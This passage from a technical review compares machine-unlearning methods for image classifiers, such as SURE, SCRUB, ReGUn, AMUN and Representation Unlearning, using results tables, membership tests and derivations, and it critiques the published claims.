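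| Method | Epochs | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Test dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | best | 1.0 ± 0.63 | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.27 | 0.84 ± 0.28 |
| L1-sparse | best | 3.0 ± 1.10 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 2.04 ± 1.57 |
| SCRUB | best | 2.0 ± 2.53 | 1.50 ± 0.64 | 1.26 ± 0.30 | 1.68 ± 1.15 |
| Random labels | best | 4.2 ± 2.56 | 7.82 ± 2.09 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 2.34 ± 1.56 |
| SURE | mean of top five | 2.52 ± 1.20 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 2.41 ± 0.96 |
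| L1-sparse | mean of top five | 3.0 ± 1.46 | 2.15 ± 0.50 | 1.48 ± 0.14 | 2.53 ± 1.07 |
| SCRUB | mean of top five | 3.88 ± 2.57 | 1.33 ± 0.51 | 1.02 ± 0.36 | 2.24 ± 1.23 |
| Random labels | mean of top five | 14.64 ± 2.50 | 6.37 ± 2.24 | 0.88 ± 0.81 | 3.34 ± 0.56 |

At the best epoch, SURE had the smallest gap from the retrained model on everything except the retain set, where L1-sparse matched that model almost exactly. The forget sets appear to contain 100 images each, so one percentage point is one image. On the forget set, SURE then leads L1-sparse by two images and SCRUB by one. Two retrained networks would probably differ by that much. On the retain set, a gap of 0.46 points is about 200 images.

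When results are averaged over five epochs, SURE's gap on the forget set rises to 2.52 points. This is about half a point smaller than L1-sparse's gap, but the spread between runs is more than twice that difference. SCRUB does slightly better than SURE on test dogs. SURE still has the smallest gaps on the retain and test sets, and L1-sparse loses its near-perfect match on retained images. The averages are probably a better guide to practical use, where the best epoch is hard to identify.

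The selection rule may also have put SCRUB at a disadvantage. Sepahvand and colleagues chose the epoch with the best trade-off for the other methods, but for SCRUB they followed the rule in its original paper.

L1-sparse was a close second to SURE and ran faster when the forget images came from all ten classes. When the request was to forget all the dog images, SURE had the smallest gap on every accuracy measure.

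### Scrambled images

To test more directly whether unlearning removes memorised content, Sepahvand and colleagues planted "canaries" in the training data, which are unusual examples used to detect memorisation. They replaced 50 of the 1,000 random images in a forget set with completely scrambled images and trained the original network on the result. A network can reliably label a scrambled image correctly only by memorising it.

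SURE had smaller accuracy gaps than every competitor on the scrambled images, the other 950 forget images, the retain set and the test set. These results are better evidence that SURE removes memorised content than those on ordinary photographs, but they measure only accuracy. If the held-out set contained no scrambled images, the discriminator could have picked out those in the forget set by their appearance, and the extractor would have learned to give them the features of ordinary photographs. Retraining would not push a network to do this.

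### Small forget sets

A company that receives deletion requests can't tune its method again for each one, so Sepahvand and colleagues tuned every method on 500 images from one class and then used the same settings to remove 500, 100 and 10 images. L1-sparse and SCRUB did about as well as SURE with 500 images, but they did worse with 100, and the gap was wider with 10.

SURE's lead is somewhat surprising, because its discriminator can easily memorise so few images. Any such overfitting evidently did not do enough harm to eliminate the lead. The estimates are rough, however, because with ten forget images, each image counts for ten percentage points of accuracy, and five runs cover only 50 images. The experiment also tested transfer only from larger sets to smaller ones.

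SURE's results changed little when its learning rate and the weight of its retain loss were varied by up to 20% in either direction, with a forget set of 100 images. The paper contrasts this with another method, Influence Unlearning, whose average gap fluctuated by about 40 points. That figure comes from an earlier, separate study, so the comparison isn't controlled.

### Mislabelled images

To test whether unlearning can repair a model, Sepahvand and colleagues swapped the labels of 1% of the images in classes 0 (aeroplanes) and 1 (cars), trained a network on the result, and used the mislabelled images as the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the network then gives these images their correct labels, which it has to learn from the other aeroplanes and cars. The table therefore shows error rates instead of gaps.

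| Method | Errors on retained images | Errors on mislabelled images | Errors on test images | Errors on test aeroplanes and cars | Test aeroplanes called cars, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.08% | 12.25% | 22.75% | 16% | 29.4 |
| L1-sparse | 0.08% | 12.25% | 22.18% | 15% | 27.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.32% | 10.5% | 25.36% | 17% | 35.6 |
| Bad teacher | 1.17% | 8.75% | 27.67% | 35% | 11.6 |
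| Random labels | 13.65% | 19.75% | 26.53% | 17% | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.77% | 29.75% | 26.89% | 32% | 17.4 |

SURE and L1-sparse did about equally well, with L1-sparse very slightly ahead on test images. SCRUB and the bad teacher corrected more of the mislabelled images but made more errors elsewhere. The bad teacher's low rate of confusing aeroplanes with cars is misleading, because it misclassified 35% of them, mostly as something else.

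Boundary shrinking left 86% of the mislabelled images misclassified. The published figures for NegGrad+ contradict each other because they show no errors on retained images but 3,960 retained images confused between the two classes. The figures for boundary expansion have a similar problem.

L1-sparse has no discriminator and never trains on the forget set. Its result suggests that continuing to train on the rest of the data, with a penalty on the weights, may be enough when that data clearly contradicts the wrong labels.

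### Other datasets, a transformer and running time

CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. On CINIC-10, SURE had the smallest gaps on most measures, both for 1,000 scattered images and for 100 images from one class. L1-sparse again came second and was ahead on a few measures.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Sepahvand and colleagues compared SURE only with L1-sparse, SCRUB and fine-tuning. The forget sets contained either 1,000 scattered images or 400 images from one class. SURE did best on nearly every measure except running time. For scattered images, however, the researchers found no settings at which SCRUB or fine-tuning made the network forget the images without destroying the rest of what it had learned, so those results are little evidence of how SURE would compare with either method at better settings.

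They also tested SURE on ViT-Small, trained on CIFAR-10. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. SURE was slightly ahead of L1-sparse at forgetting 1,000 scattered images. For ten images from one class, SURE won on four measures and L1-sparse on three, which is close to a tie for such small forget sets.

Each method's running time is measured as a fraction of the time needed to retrain from scratch. SURE was slower than L1-sparse because it also trains the discriminator, and with scattered images it needed more updates than the other methods. The fraction excludes the time spent on tuning, which meant running each method repeatedly. Tuning time matters less if the same settings work for many requests, as the experiments with smaller forget sets suggest they might.

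### Membership tests on outputs and on features

Two of the membership tests use only the network's outputs. In the first, the tester trains a classifier to tell forget images from test images by the network's loss on them. If the classifier is more accurate than it is with a retrained model, the network still responds differently to forget images than to unseen ones. In the second, the tester trains a classifier to tell training images from test images by the network's confidence in its predictions, then applies it to the forget images. The result is the share of forget images that the classifier classifies as unseen, which Sepahvand and colleagues also compared with the share for a retrained model.

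When the forget set consisted of scattered images, the methods scored similarly on the tests. Nearly all of them did equally well on the first test, so a good score there is weak evidence for any of them. The differences were larger when the forget set contained 100 dogs, and SURE came closest to the retrained model on both tests. It also came closest when the forget set contained every dog.

The other two tests apply the same checks to the features. They use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to a group based on the known groups of the stored feature vectors closest to its own. Sepahvand and colleagues chose it because the feature space has many dimensions and the forget set can be very small. SURE had the smallest gap on both tests.

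Of the two results, the one on telling forget images from test images by their features is weaker evidence for SURE. SURE trains its discriminator to make almost exactly this distinction and its extractor to prevent it. Only the type of classifier and the sample of unseen images differ. SURE should therefore have an advantage on this test over a method that ignores features.

The version that compares training images with test images is more independent, because SURE's discriminator never receives the retain set. The test's classifier can pick up signs of training that the discriminator could not have learned. This makes SURE's good result more informative, although moving the forget features towards those of unseen images should also help on this test. Both feature tests used forget sets of only ten dog images, so in the second one a single image changes a run's result by ten percentage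 points.

### Comparing the weights

If SURE works as intended, the unlearned network might also resemble the retrained one in its weights. To check this, Sepahvand and colleagues aligned the two networks with Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. They then measured the Euclidean distance between their penultimate-layer weights.

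Unlearning methods with a smaller distance tended to have a smaller average gap. L1-sparse had the smallest distance and SURE the second smallest, but SURE had the smallest average gap. In two-dimensional maps of the features, SURE's map looked most like the retrained network's, followed by L1-sparse's.

The correlation supports the idea that good unlearning brings a network closer to the retrained one internally, but it comes from only a few methods. The average gap also includes the feature test that SURE trains against. And a penalty on the size of the weights could reduce the distance whether or not it improves unlearning, because when two weight vectors point in unrelated directions, shrinking one brings it closer to the other. The distance between two networks retrained with different random seeds would be a useful baseline, since no unlearning method needs to come closer than that.

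### Requests and attacks the experiments did not cover

The largest removal in these experiments was a single class, a tenth of the training data. For scattered images, the reported results cover removals of at most 1,000, although Sepahvand and colleagues tuned the settings on 5,000. These results are weak evidence of how the method would perform if someone had to remove a third of a dataset. The retain set would then be a weaker guide to what the network should preserve, and SURE would need a very large held-out set to match the removed data.

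None of the four membership tests adjusts for the individual image. A stronger attack would compare the network's loss on an image with the losses of networks trained with and without that image. Such an attack can detect a few badly forgotten images even when the forget set as a whole looks like unseen data.

The experiments also include no language models, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues later argued that SURE does not apply to them directly. An image classifier has one feature vector per image to change, but a language model computes a new one for every token (a word or piece of a word).

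### SURE in later comparisons

In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) object to the complexity of adversarial training. They instead train a small transformation of the network's features, leaving its weights unchanged.

*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a competing method for removing a whole class, which deletes that class's direction from the features and trains the extractor to reproduce the result. The supplement to the 2026 conference version includes two baselines for removing aeroplanes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: SURE and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

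Besides accuracy, Le and colleagues measured how similar each network's features were to those of the original network. Their measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, starts from the inner products between the feature vectors of every pair of images. If the matrices X and Y hold the two networks' features, with one row per image, then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The numerator multiplies the two tables of inner products entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the features does not change it. The representation unlearning score (RUS) is the harmonic mean of the CKA on retained classes and one minus the CKA on the forgotten class.

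| Network | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on aeroplanes | CKA on aeroplanes | CKA on retained classes | RUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.61% | 94.73% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 94.68% | 0.00% | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.96% | 0.00% | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SURE | 92.50% | 2.60% | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| SCRUB | 93.34% | 3.80% | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 92.72% | 0.78% | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
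| POUR | 92.86% | 0.37% | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The rows for the retrained network and fine-tuning come from the main paper, whose set-up appears to be the same, since it gives identical scores for POUR. A higher RUS isn't always better, because the score rises with any change to the features of the forgotten class, even beyond what retraining would cause. POUR scores 0.85, above the retrained model's 0.84. Comparing each method's CKA with the retrained model's is more useful. On retained classes, SURE is within 0.01 of the retrained model. On aeroplanes, SURE's features remain more similar to the original network's than the retrained model's do, at 0.34 against 0.26, and all the other methods in the table are closer to the retrained model's value.

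The most awkward result for SURE is that fine-tuning came closer to the retrained model on every measure in the table, whereas Sepahvand and colleagues had found SURE more accurate than fine-tuning when removing a whole class. The difference may be due to tuning, since the supplement doesn't say how Le and colleagues chose SURE's settings. Their networks also overfit far less. A discriminator should help least when the request covers a whole class, since held-out and forgotten aeroplanes may have similar features even before unlearning.

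## Other training objectives with the same aim

SURE trains a discriminator on the network's features, using real images from both the forget set and a held-out set. Other methods with the same aim use an opponent that receives only the network's outputs, a fixed target instead of an opponent, or generated images instead of real ones. Each has some practical advantage over SURE, but none offers a guarantee, and neither does SURE.

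### A membership tester as the opponent

Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, describe unlearning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower gives the best possible response. The leader is the unlearner, who releases a modified network. The follower is an auditor, who can query the network but has no access to its weights, and who tries to tell forget images from images the network never trained on. The unlearner anticipates this and looks for a network against which even the auditor's best response does badly.

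The auditor runs equal numbers of forget and held-out images through the network and records an output for each one, which can be the loss or the full list of class probabilities. The auditor then fits a classifier to some of these outputs and scores it on the rest. Write θ for all the network's weights, a for the auditor's classifier, T(θ) for the outputs used to fit it, V(θ) for the outputs used to score it, and M for the score, such as accuracy. The auditor chooses

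a*(θ) = the classifier a that maximises M(T(θ); a).

If M(V(θ); a*(θ)) is high, the network still responds differently to the forget images. The unlearner therefore minimises

C(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ M(V(θ); a*(θ)),

where L_retain is the usual loss on the retain set and λ is the weight of the auditor's score.

Using outputs has two advantages. An auditor that applies a linear classifier to the loss alone can only choose a threshold, so it can't memorise a small forget set as a discriminator in 512 dimensions can. The loss also depends on the correct label, so an auditor can detect differences in accuracy that SURE's discriminator, which doesn't receive labels, can miss. The main disadvantage is that the features may still differ in ways that don't affect the outputs.

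The game between unlearner and auditor is better suited to unlearning scattered examples than whole classes. When Di and colleagues retrained a network without one class of CIFAR-10, an auditor could tell images of that class from ordinary test images 99% of the time, because the network had never learned to recognize the class. An unlearner that defeated this auditor would make its network less like the retrained one.

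### Differentiating through the auditor's response

To lower C by gradient descent, the unlearner needs the slope of the auditor's score with respect to θ. Changing θ affects the score in two ways. It changes the outputs that the auditor has to classify, and it also changes the outputs that the auditor learns from, which leads to a different classifier. The full derivative is

dM/dθ = ∂M/∂V · dV/dθ + ∂M/∂a · da*/dT · dT/dθ.

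The formula in the paper contains only the second term, although software that differentiates the whole calculation would normally include both.

SURE doesn't need the second term, because its extractor and discriminator optimise the same loss in opposite directions. In the Stackelberg game, the auditor optimises the score on one set of outputs, while the unlearner is penalised for the score on another. The auditor's classifier is generally not optimal for the second set, so small changes to the classifier affect the unlearner's penalty.

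The difficult part is da*/dT, because there is usually no formula that gives the best classifier directly from its training data. But one can often write down equations f(T, a) = 0 that the best classifier must satisfy. If T changes slightly, a has to change so that the equations still hold. The implicit function theorem turns this into

da*/dT = −(∂f/∂a)⁻¹ ∂f/∂T.

(The 2024 text prints the two derivatives of f in swapped positions.)

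For the auditor, Di and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Given points x_i with labels y_i of +1 or −1, it minimises ½‖a‖² subject to y_i(a·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every point. This is a convex problem, so a solution is optimal exactly when it satisfies a standard set of equations and inequalities, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Besides the original constraints, these require a multiplier m_i ≥ 0 for each point such that

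a = Σ m_i y_i x_i,

Σ m_i y_i = 0, and

m_i (y_i(a·x_i + b) − 1) = 0 for every i.

The last line means that only points exactly on the edge of the margin, called support vectors, can have a multiplier above zero.

A small example shows what the derivative does. Suppose the auditor receives only losses, the highest loss on any forget image is 0.1, and the lowest on any held-out image is 0.5. These two images are the support vectors, so 0.1a + b = 1 and 0.5a + b = −1. This gives a = −5 and b = 1.5, with the boundary at a loss of 0.3. If the network changes so that the forget image's loss rises by a small amount h, then a must change by −12.5h and b by 6.25h for both equations to hold. A rise of 0.02 therefore moves the boundary to about 0.31. Small changes in the other images' losses don't move the boundary.

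Di and colleagues' worked example uses a hard-margin SVM, which requires a boundary that perfectly separates the forget images from the held-out images. If a forget image has a higher loss than some held-out image, no single loss threshold can separate the two groups, and the problem has no solution. Successful unlearning should make the groups overlap, so a practical auditor needs a soft-margin SVM, which allows points on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them.

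Each round of the algorithm begins with an ordinary training step on the retain set. The program then computes the outputs for the forget and held-out images, solves the auditor's problem with a convex solver that also supplies the derivative, and takes a second step to lower the auditor's score. Because accuracy changes in jumps, it has no useful slope, so the program uses a smooth measure such as the logistic loss instead. Finding the best possible network is NP-hard in general, so the method is designed to find a good one.

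The matrix inversion in the derivative takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables and constraints. An SVM has one constraint per image, so doubling the number of images in the auditor's problem makes this step take about eight times as long. In the experiments, removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 still took only about 1.5 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for retraining and half a minute for fine-tuning.

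Di and colleagues also switched the opponent off by setting λ to zero, a comparison missing from the SURE experiments. Over ten runs, the auditor brought the losses on forget and test images closer together, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 it also made a membership test less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 it raised test accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that an opponent adds something to plain fine-tuning. But varying λ from 0.05 to 5 produced no consistent trend towards the retrained model, so giving the opponent more weight is not a reliable way to improve the result.

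### An attacker network trained in alternation

One can avoid the matrix inversion by making the attacker a neural network and updating it in turn with the classifier, much as SURE does. Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning*, took this approach. Their attacker is a small transformer that receives the class probabilities p(x), the correct label and a measure of how much the prediction changes when noise is added to the image:

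Δ(x) = average over ten samples of noise ε of ‖p(x) − p(x + ε)‖.

They trained the attacker for 1,000 steps before unlearning began, so that its gradients would be informative from the start.

A fully solved SVM always keeps up with changes in the network it audits, but a linear SVM can detect only linear differences. The transformer can detect more complicated patterns, but it gets only one update at a time, like SURE's discriminator, so it can fall behind those changes.

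Sharma and colleagues noticed another problem, which supports SURE's choice of working on features. Their classifier tended to defeat the attacker by adjusting its final layer, while the features of forget and unseen images remained different. They therefore added a loss on the features, adapted from Barlow Twins, a method for training networks without labels. It takes a batch of forget images and a batch of held-out images and computes the correlation C_ij between feature i in the first batch and feature j in the second. The added loss is

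Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + 0.005 Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²,

which is lowest when matching features are perfectly correlated and different features are uncorrelated.

Barlow Twins applies this loss to two altered copies of the same image, which ought to have the same features. A forget image and a held-out image are different pictures, so if the program pairs them at random, even a retrained network would have correlations near zero. The loss therefore pushes towards something retraining wouldn't produce. But it had a weight of only 0.001, and its effect was small. The average gap from the retrained model over four measures fell from 2.61 to 2.32 points on CIFAR-10, and from 5.71 to 5.48 on CIFAR-100.

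The method only partly removed scattered examples. It was used to remove a random tenth of the training images, and the table shows how many of those images the network then misclassified.

| Dataset | Retrained | Attacker network | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% | 10.5% | 0.1% |

Running time was again about a tenth of that for retraining on CIFAR-10, at 8 minutes against 82.

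Whole classes were much easier to forget. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified every image of the removed class, and its accuracy on test images was 93.2%, compared with 94.8% after retraining. Forgetting a class was so much easier than preserving the others that Sharma and colleagues switched off the attacker after 30 steps. Those steps probably mattered, because after fine-tuning alone, the network still recognised more than 90% of the images in the removed class.

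### Distilling predictions on unseen images

An opponent is useful because it detects how forget images differ from unseen ones. It is unnecessary if one can directly estimate what the network should predict for the forget images. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) make this estimate from held-out images. Their method, ReGUn, uses distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's predictions.

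At each step, the program draws a batch of forget images and a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class. It runs the held-out images through a frozen copy of the original network and averages the predictions:

q = average over the held-out batch of p₀(x).

Here p₀(x) is the frozen network's list of class probabilities for the image x. Training then lowers

λ_f × (average over the forget batch of KL(q‖p(x))) + λ_r × L_retain,

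where p(x) is the current network's prediction and λ_f and λ_r are weights.

This avoids the vanishing gradients and unstable updates that can occur with a discriminator. It requires one extra pass of the held-out batch through the frozen network, without computing gradients. One can also compute those predictions once and store them.

The frozen network was trained on the forget set. To check whether it could still serve as a target, Mirlach and colleagues compared its predictions on held-out images with those of a retrained network. The two networks disagreed about individual images, but averaging over a batch removed between 88% and 97% of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement was smaller than the effect of drawing a different held-out batch. The frozen network is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a retrained one when the forget set is a random sample. When the forget set was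 a whole class, the differences didn't average out, and a retrained network gave a better target.

Averaging creates a more serious problem, because every forget image in a batch gets the same target. Suppose a CIFAR-10 batch contains 100 forget images, ten from each class, and the held-out batch has the same mixture. The average prediction on the held-out batch is then about 10% for every class, so the target for a photograph of a dog is only about 10% "dog". A retrained network would usually be confident that the photograph shows a dog. If it gives 94% to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other nine, KL(q‖p) is about 2.2, compared with zero for a network that gives every class 10%. The target is therefore nearly uniform when a batch is spread evenly over the classes, although Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform one.

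The forget loss therefore favours predictions that retraining would not produce, and the method relies on the retain loss to counteract it. The retain set contains thousands of similar dog images, and the network can't easily stop recognising the forgotten dogs while still recognising the others. This seems to work fairly well. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 forgotten, the final network classified 96.7% of the forget images correctly, against 94.3% for a retrained network. In most tests, drawing the held-out images without regard to class worked almost as well as matching the classes, as expected if both give a nearly uniform target. A more faithful version might compute a separate average for each class, so that the target for a forgotten dog came only from held-out dogs.

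The next table gives the average gap from the retrained model, in percentage points, across four measures. These are accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the AUC of a membership test, which is the probability that the test ranks a forget image above an unseen one. Swin-T is an image transformer, and AMUN, discussed below, is a method based on altered images.

| Network and dataset | Share forgotten | ReGUn | AMUN | SalUn | Fine-tuning |
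|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.21 | 3.94 | 1.64 | 2.88 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.00 | 1.46 | 2.48 | 2.79 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 1.48 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.39 |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 5.82 | 6.55 | 3.73 | 6.60 |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 3.05 | 5.93 | 7.03 | 6.32 |
| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 1.37 | 5.34 | 5.36 | 5.70 |

Of the ten unlearning methods that Mirlach and colleagues tested, ReGUn had the smallest average gap in four of these six settings. Its clearest advantage was on Swin-T with large forget sets. The averages come from only three runs and obscure a loss of general accuracy. When the forget set was 10% of the data, test accuracy was about 3 points below the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 points below on Tiny ImageNet. When it was 1% of Tiny ImageNet, ReGUn removed too much, and the network classified 53% of the forget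 images correctly, compared with 61% after retraining. A nearly uniform target could well cause this.

ReGUn also needs images that the original network never trained on. Mirlach and colleagues reserved about 9% of the original training data for this purpose. Using only a tiny fraction of those images made little difference on CIFAR-10, but the smallest samples gave worse results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

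### Moving the features without changing the extractor

Almudévar and Ortega also work without an opponent, but on features. Their method, Representation Unlearning, inserts a map f between the extractor and the classifier head, so that the head receives f(z) instead of z. In the standard version, f is linear. Training adjusts only f, using two losses:

L_r = average over retained features z of ½‖f(z) − z‖², and

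L_f = average over forget features z and features u of all training images of ½‖f(z) − u‖².

The method minimises L_r + βL_f, with β = 0.001. L_r keeps the features of the retained data where they were, and L_f moves the features of the data to be forgotten towards those of the training set as a whole.

This works well for removing whole classes, which tend to occupy their own region of the feature space. Each cell in the table gives the percent test accuracy on the retained classes, followed by that on the removed classes.

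| Dataset | Classes removed | Retrained | Representation Unlearning | Fine-tuning | AMUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.1 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 1.9 | 91.3 / 12.9 | 93.0 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 74.4 / 1.1 | 73.4 / 0.2 | 69.0 / 5.9 | 64.8 / 44.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 59.7 / 0.0 | 58.7 / 0.6 | 55.8 / 7.6 | 49.9 / 42.8 |

On Tiny ImageNet, training such a small map was 233 times as fast as retraining. A variant that needs no retained images was 757 times as fast, but its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 51.6%. This variant uses the head's weight vectors in place of real features. It relies on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around that class's weight vector by the end of training.

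According to Almudévar and Ortega, L_f makes the forget features "indistinguishable from the general population". The formula doesn't support this. Suppose f moves a forget image to the point v, and let m be the mean of all the training features u. Then

average of ‖v − u‖² = ‖v − m‖² + average of ‖u − m‖².

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the loss is lowest when v = m for every forget image. L_f alone would therefore move them all to a single point. The rest of the population is spread out around that point, so the forget images would be easy to identify.

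For example, suppose each image's feature is a single number, and the general population's features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every forget image has a feature of 0, a tester who flags everything between −0.01 and 0.01 catches all of them and fewer than 1% of the other images. SURE's discriminator would use the same difference, and the extractor would then have to spread the forget features out again.

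The mistake comes from confusing which forget image the network was given with whether it was given a forget image at all. Almudévar and Ortega derive L_f as an upper bound on how much the new features reveal about the forget images. If all of those images have the same features, the features can't be used to tell them apart, but they still reveal that an image is a forget image, which is what a membership tester wants to know.

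For scattered examples, the method has the opposite problem and changes too little. A random forget set has the same distribution of features as the retain set, and the map has only the features to go on, so it has to treat the two sets in nearly the same way. For each point z, the best compromise between the two losses is then

f(z) = (z + βm)/(1 + β).

With β = 0.001, this moves every feature about 0.1% of the way to the mean. The published membership scores are mostly consistent with such a small change. When the data to be forgotten was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a membership test was 58.0% accurate on the original network, 57.7% after unlearning and 54.2% on a retrained network. On CIFAR-100, the score rose from 70.5% to 70.9%, compared with 68.7% for the retrained network. The score improved substantially only on Tiny ImageNet, from 79.2% to 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for the retrained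 network. On CIFAR-10, unlearning closed less than a tenth of the gap between the original and retrained networks, although Almudévar and Ortega describe their membership scores as closely matching retraining.

The original extractor also remains in place. If f(z) = Az + c, then the scores are

W(Az + c) + b = (WA)z + (Wc + b),

so one can merge the map with the head, and the standard method amounts to giving the head new weights. Anyone who holds the weights can still obtain exactly the same features as before. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this and intend their method for models that outsiders can only query. They suggest training the whole extractor with the same losses as future work. That would change the stored features, but L_f would still pull them all towards one point.

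### Generated images

"Adversarial" can also refer to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. AMUN, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses such images for unlearning. For each forget image, it searches for a nearby altered version that the network assigns to a different class, then trains the network on that version with the wrong class as its label. The network also becomes less confident about the original image because the two are so close. Random labels can have a similar effect, but they often contradict what the network predicts in that region and so force larger changes to the network than AMUN's labels, which already match its predictions.

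How well AMUN works seems to depend on what it has to forget. When Mirlach and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, AMUN came closer to the retrained model than any other method they tested. When they removed 1%, it forgot too much. The network classified 88% of the forget images correctly, compared with 94% after retraining, and the membership AUC was 44%. A tester can still learn something about membership from an AUC below 50% by reversing the ranking. In Almudévar and Ortega's tests, AMUN removed one class of CIFAR-10 completely, but the network still recognised more than 40% of images from the removed classes of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

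AMUN needs the forget images as a starting point. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) deal with a case in which those images are no longer available. Suppose a company adapts a land-use classifier to another country, using unlabelled satellite images from that country, and has to make sure that the adapted model can't recognise airports. The original training data is unavailable and the new images show no airports. Devalapally and colleagues found that networks adapted with existing methods still recognised classes well in the new setting when those classes were missing from the new images.

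They start from Bayes' rule. Under some independence assumptions, it gives

log p(w | original network without airports, new images) = log p(w | original network, new images) − log p(airport data | w) + constant,

where w stands for the weights of the adapted network. The first term on the right favours weights that suit the new images, and the second favours weights that make the airport data unlikely. Since the airport data is missing, the method generates a substitute. It adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the network confidently classifies it as an airport. It then trains the network to stop doing so, while also adapting it to the new images. After each training step, it adjusts the image again to restore the network's confidence. The image therefore plays the part of the opponent: the search raises the probability of "airport" and the network lowers it.

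Adaptation is normally meant to carry every class over to the new setting, so it conflicts with unlearning. Devalapally and colleagues use rescaled labels for the generated image to reduce this conflict, and report that their method removes the classes about as well as retraining. The main concern is that a network might learn to reject generated images and still recognise real ones, because it can classify an image as an airport even when the image looks nothing like one. Regenerating the image at every step makes this less likely, but only testing on real photographs of the forgotten class can rule it out.

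### Which method suits which request

The choice of method depends mostly on who will have access to the network and which data still exists. Representation Unlearning removes a class with very little compute, and it is suitable if outsiders can only send queries. If the weights will be public, the extractor itself has to change. Running times come from different computers and requests, so the table compares them with retraining where the original papers make this possible.

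| Method | What the opponent receives | Data needed | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | Features | Forget, retain and held-out sets | Trains a discriminator; more updates than other methods for scattered examples | Can memorise small forget sets; can miss differences within a class |
| Stackelberg game | Losses or class probabilities | Forget, retain and held-out sets | About a tenth of retraining on CIFAR-10; rises with the cube of the auditor's problem | Features can remain different; wrong target for whole classes |
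| Alternating attacker | Class probabilities, labels and sensitivity to noise | Forget, retain and held-out sets | About a tenth of retraining on CIFAR-10 | Removes scattered examples only partly |
| ReGUn | No opponent | Forget, retain and held-out sets, preferably with labels | One extra forward pass per step | Gives all forget images in a batch the same target, often nearly uniform |
| Representation Unlearning | No opponent | Forget and retain sets, or the forget set alone | 1/233 of retraining on Tiny ImageNet | Leaves the extractor unchanged; has little effect on scattered examples |
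| AMUN | No second network; a search alters the forget images | Forget and retain sets | A search for each forget image | Can remove too much from small forget sets and too little from whole classes |
| Generated class images | The network's probability for the forgotten class | The names of the classes and unlabelled images from the new setting | An image search at every step | Generated images may not resemble real ones |

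## Removing an attribute instead of examples

A hospital may want a network that estimates a patient's age from a brain scan without relying on which scanner made the image. Training still uses all the data, but the aim is a feature extractor whose features φ(x) don't reveal the attribute, in this case the scanner.

Adversarial training needs only small changes for this. The discriminator now predicts the attribute, and gradient reversal trains the extractor to make it fail. All the examples can come from the ordinary training data, so training doesn't require a held-out set, but someone has to label the examples with the attribute. If A is the attribute, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as

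I(φ(x); A) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces one's uncertainty about the attribute. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent.

Researchers usually have no retrained model to compare with, so they train a classifier to predict the attribute and compare its accuracy with chance. But independence means that no classifier can beat chance, and an experiment can only try a few.

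### Hidden demographics in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading the discriminator's own accuracy can be. They trained a small network to read a tweet and predict either its sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and trained a discriminator to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's features. The race labels were estimated from the author's dialect and location. The tweets were split evenly between the two groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

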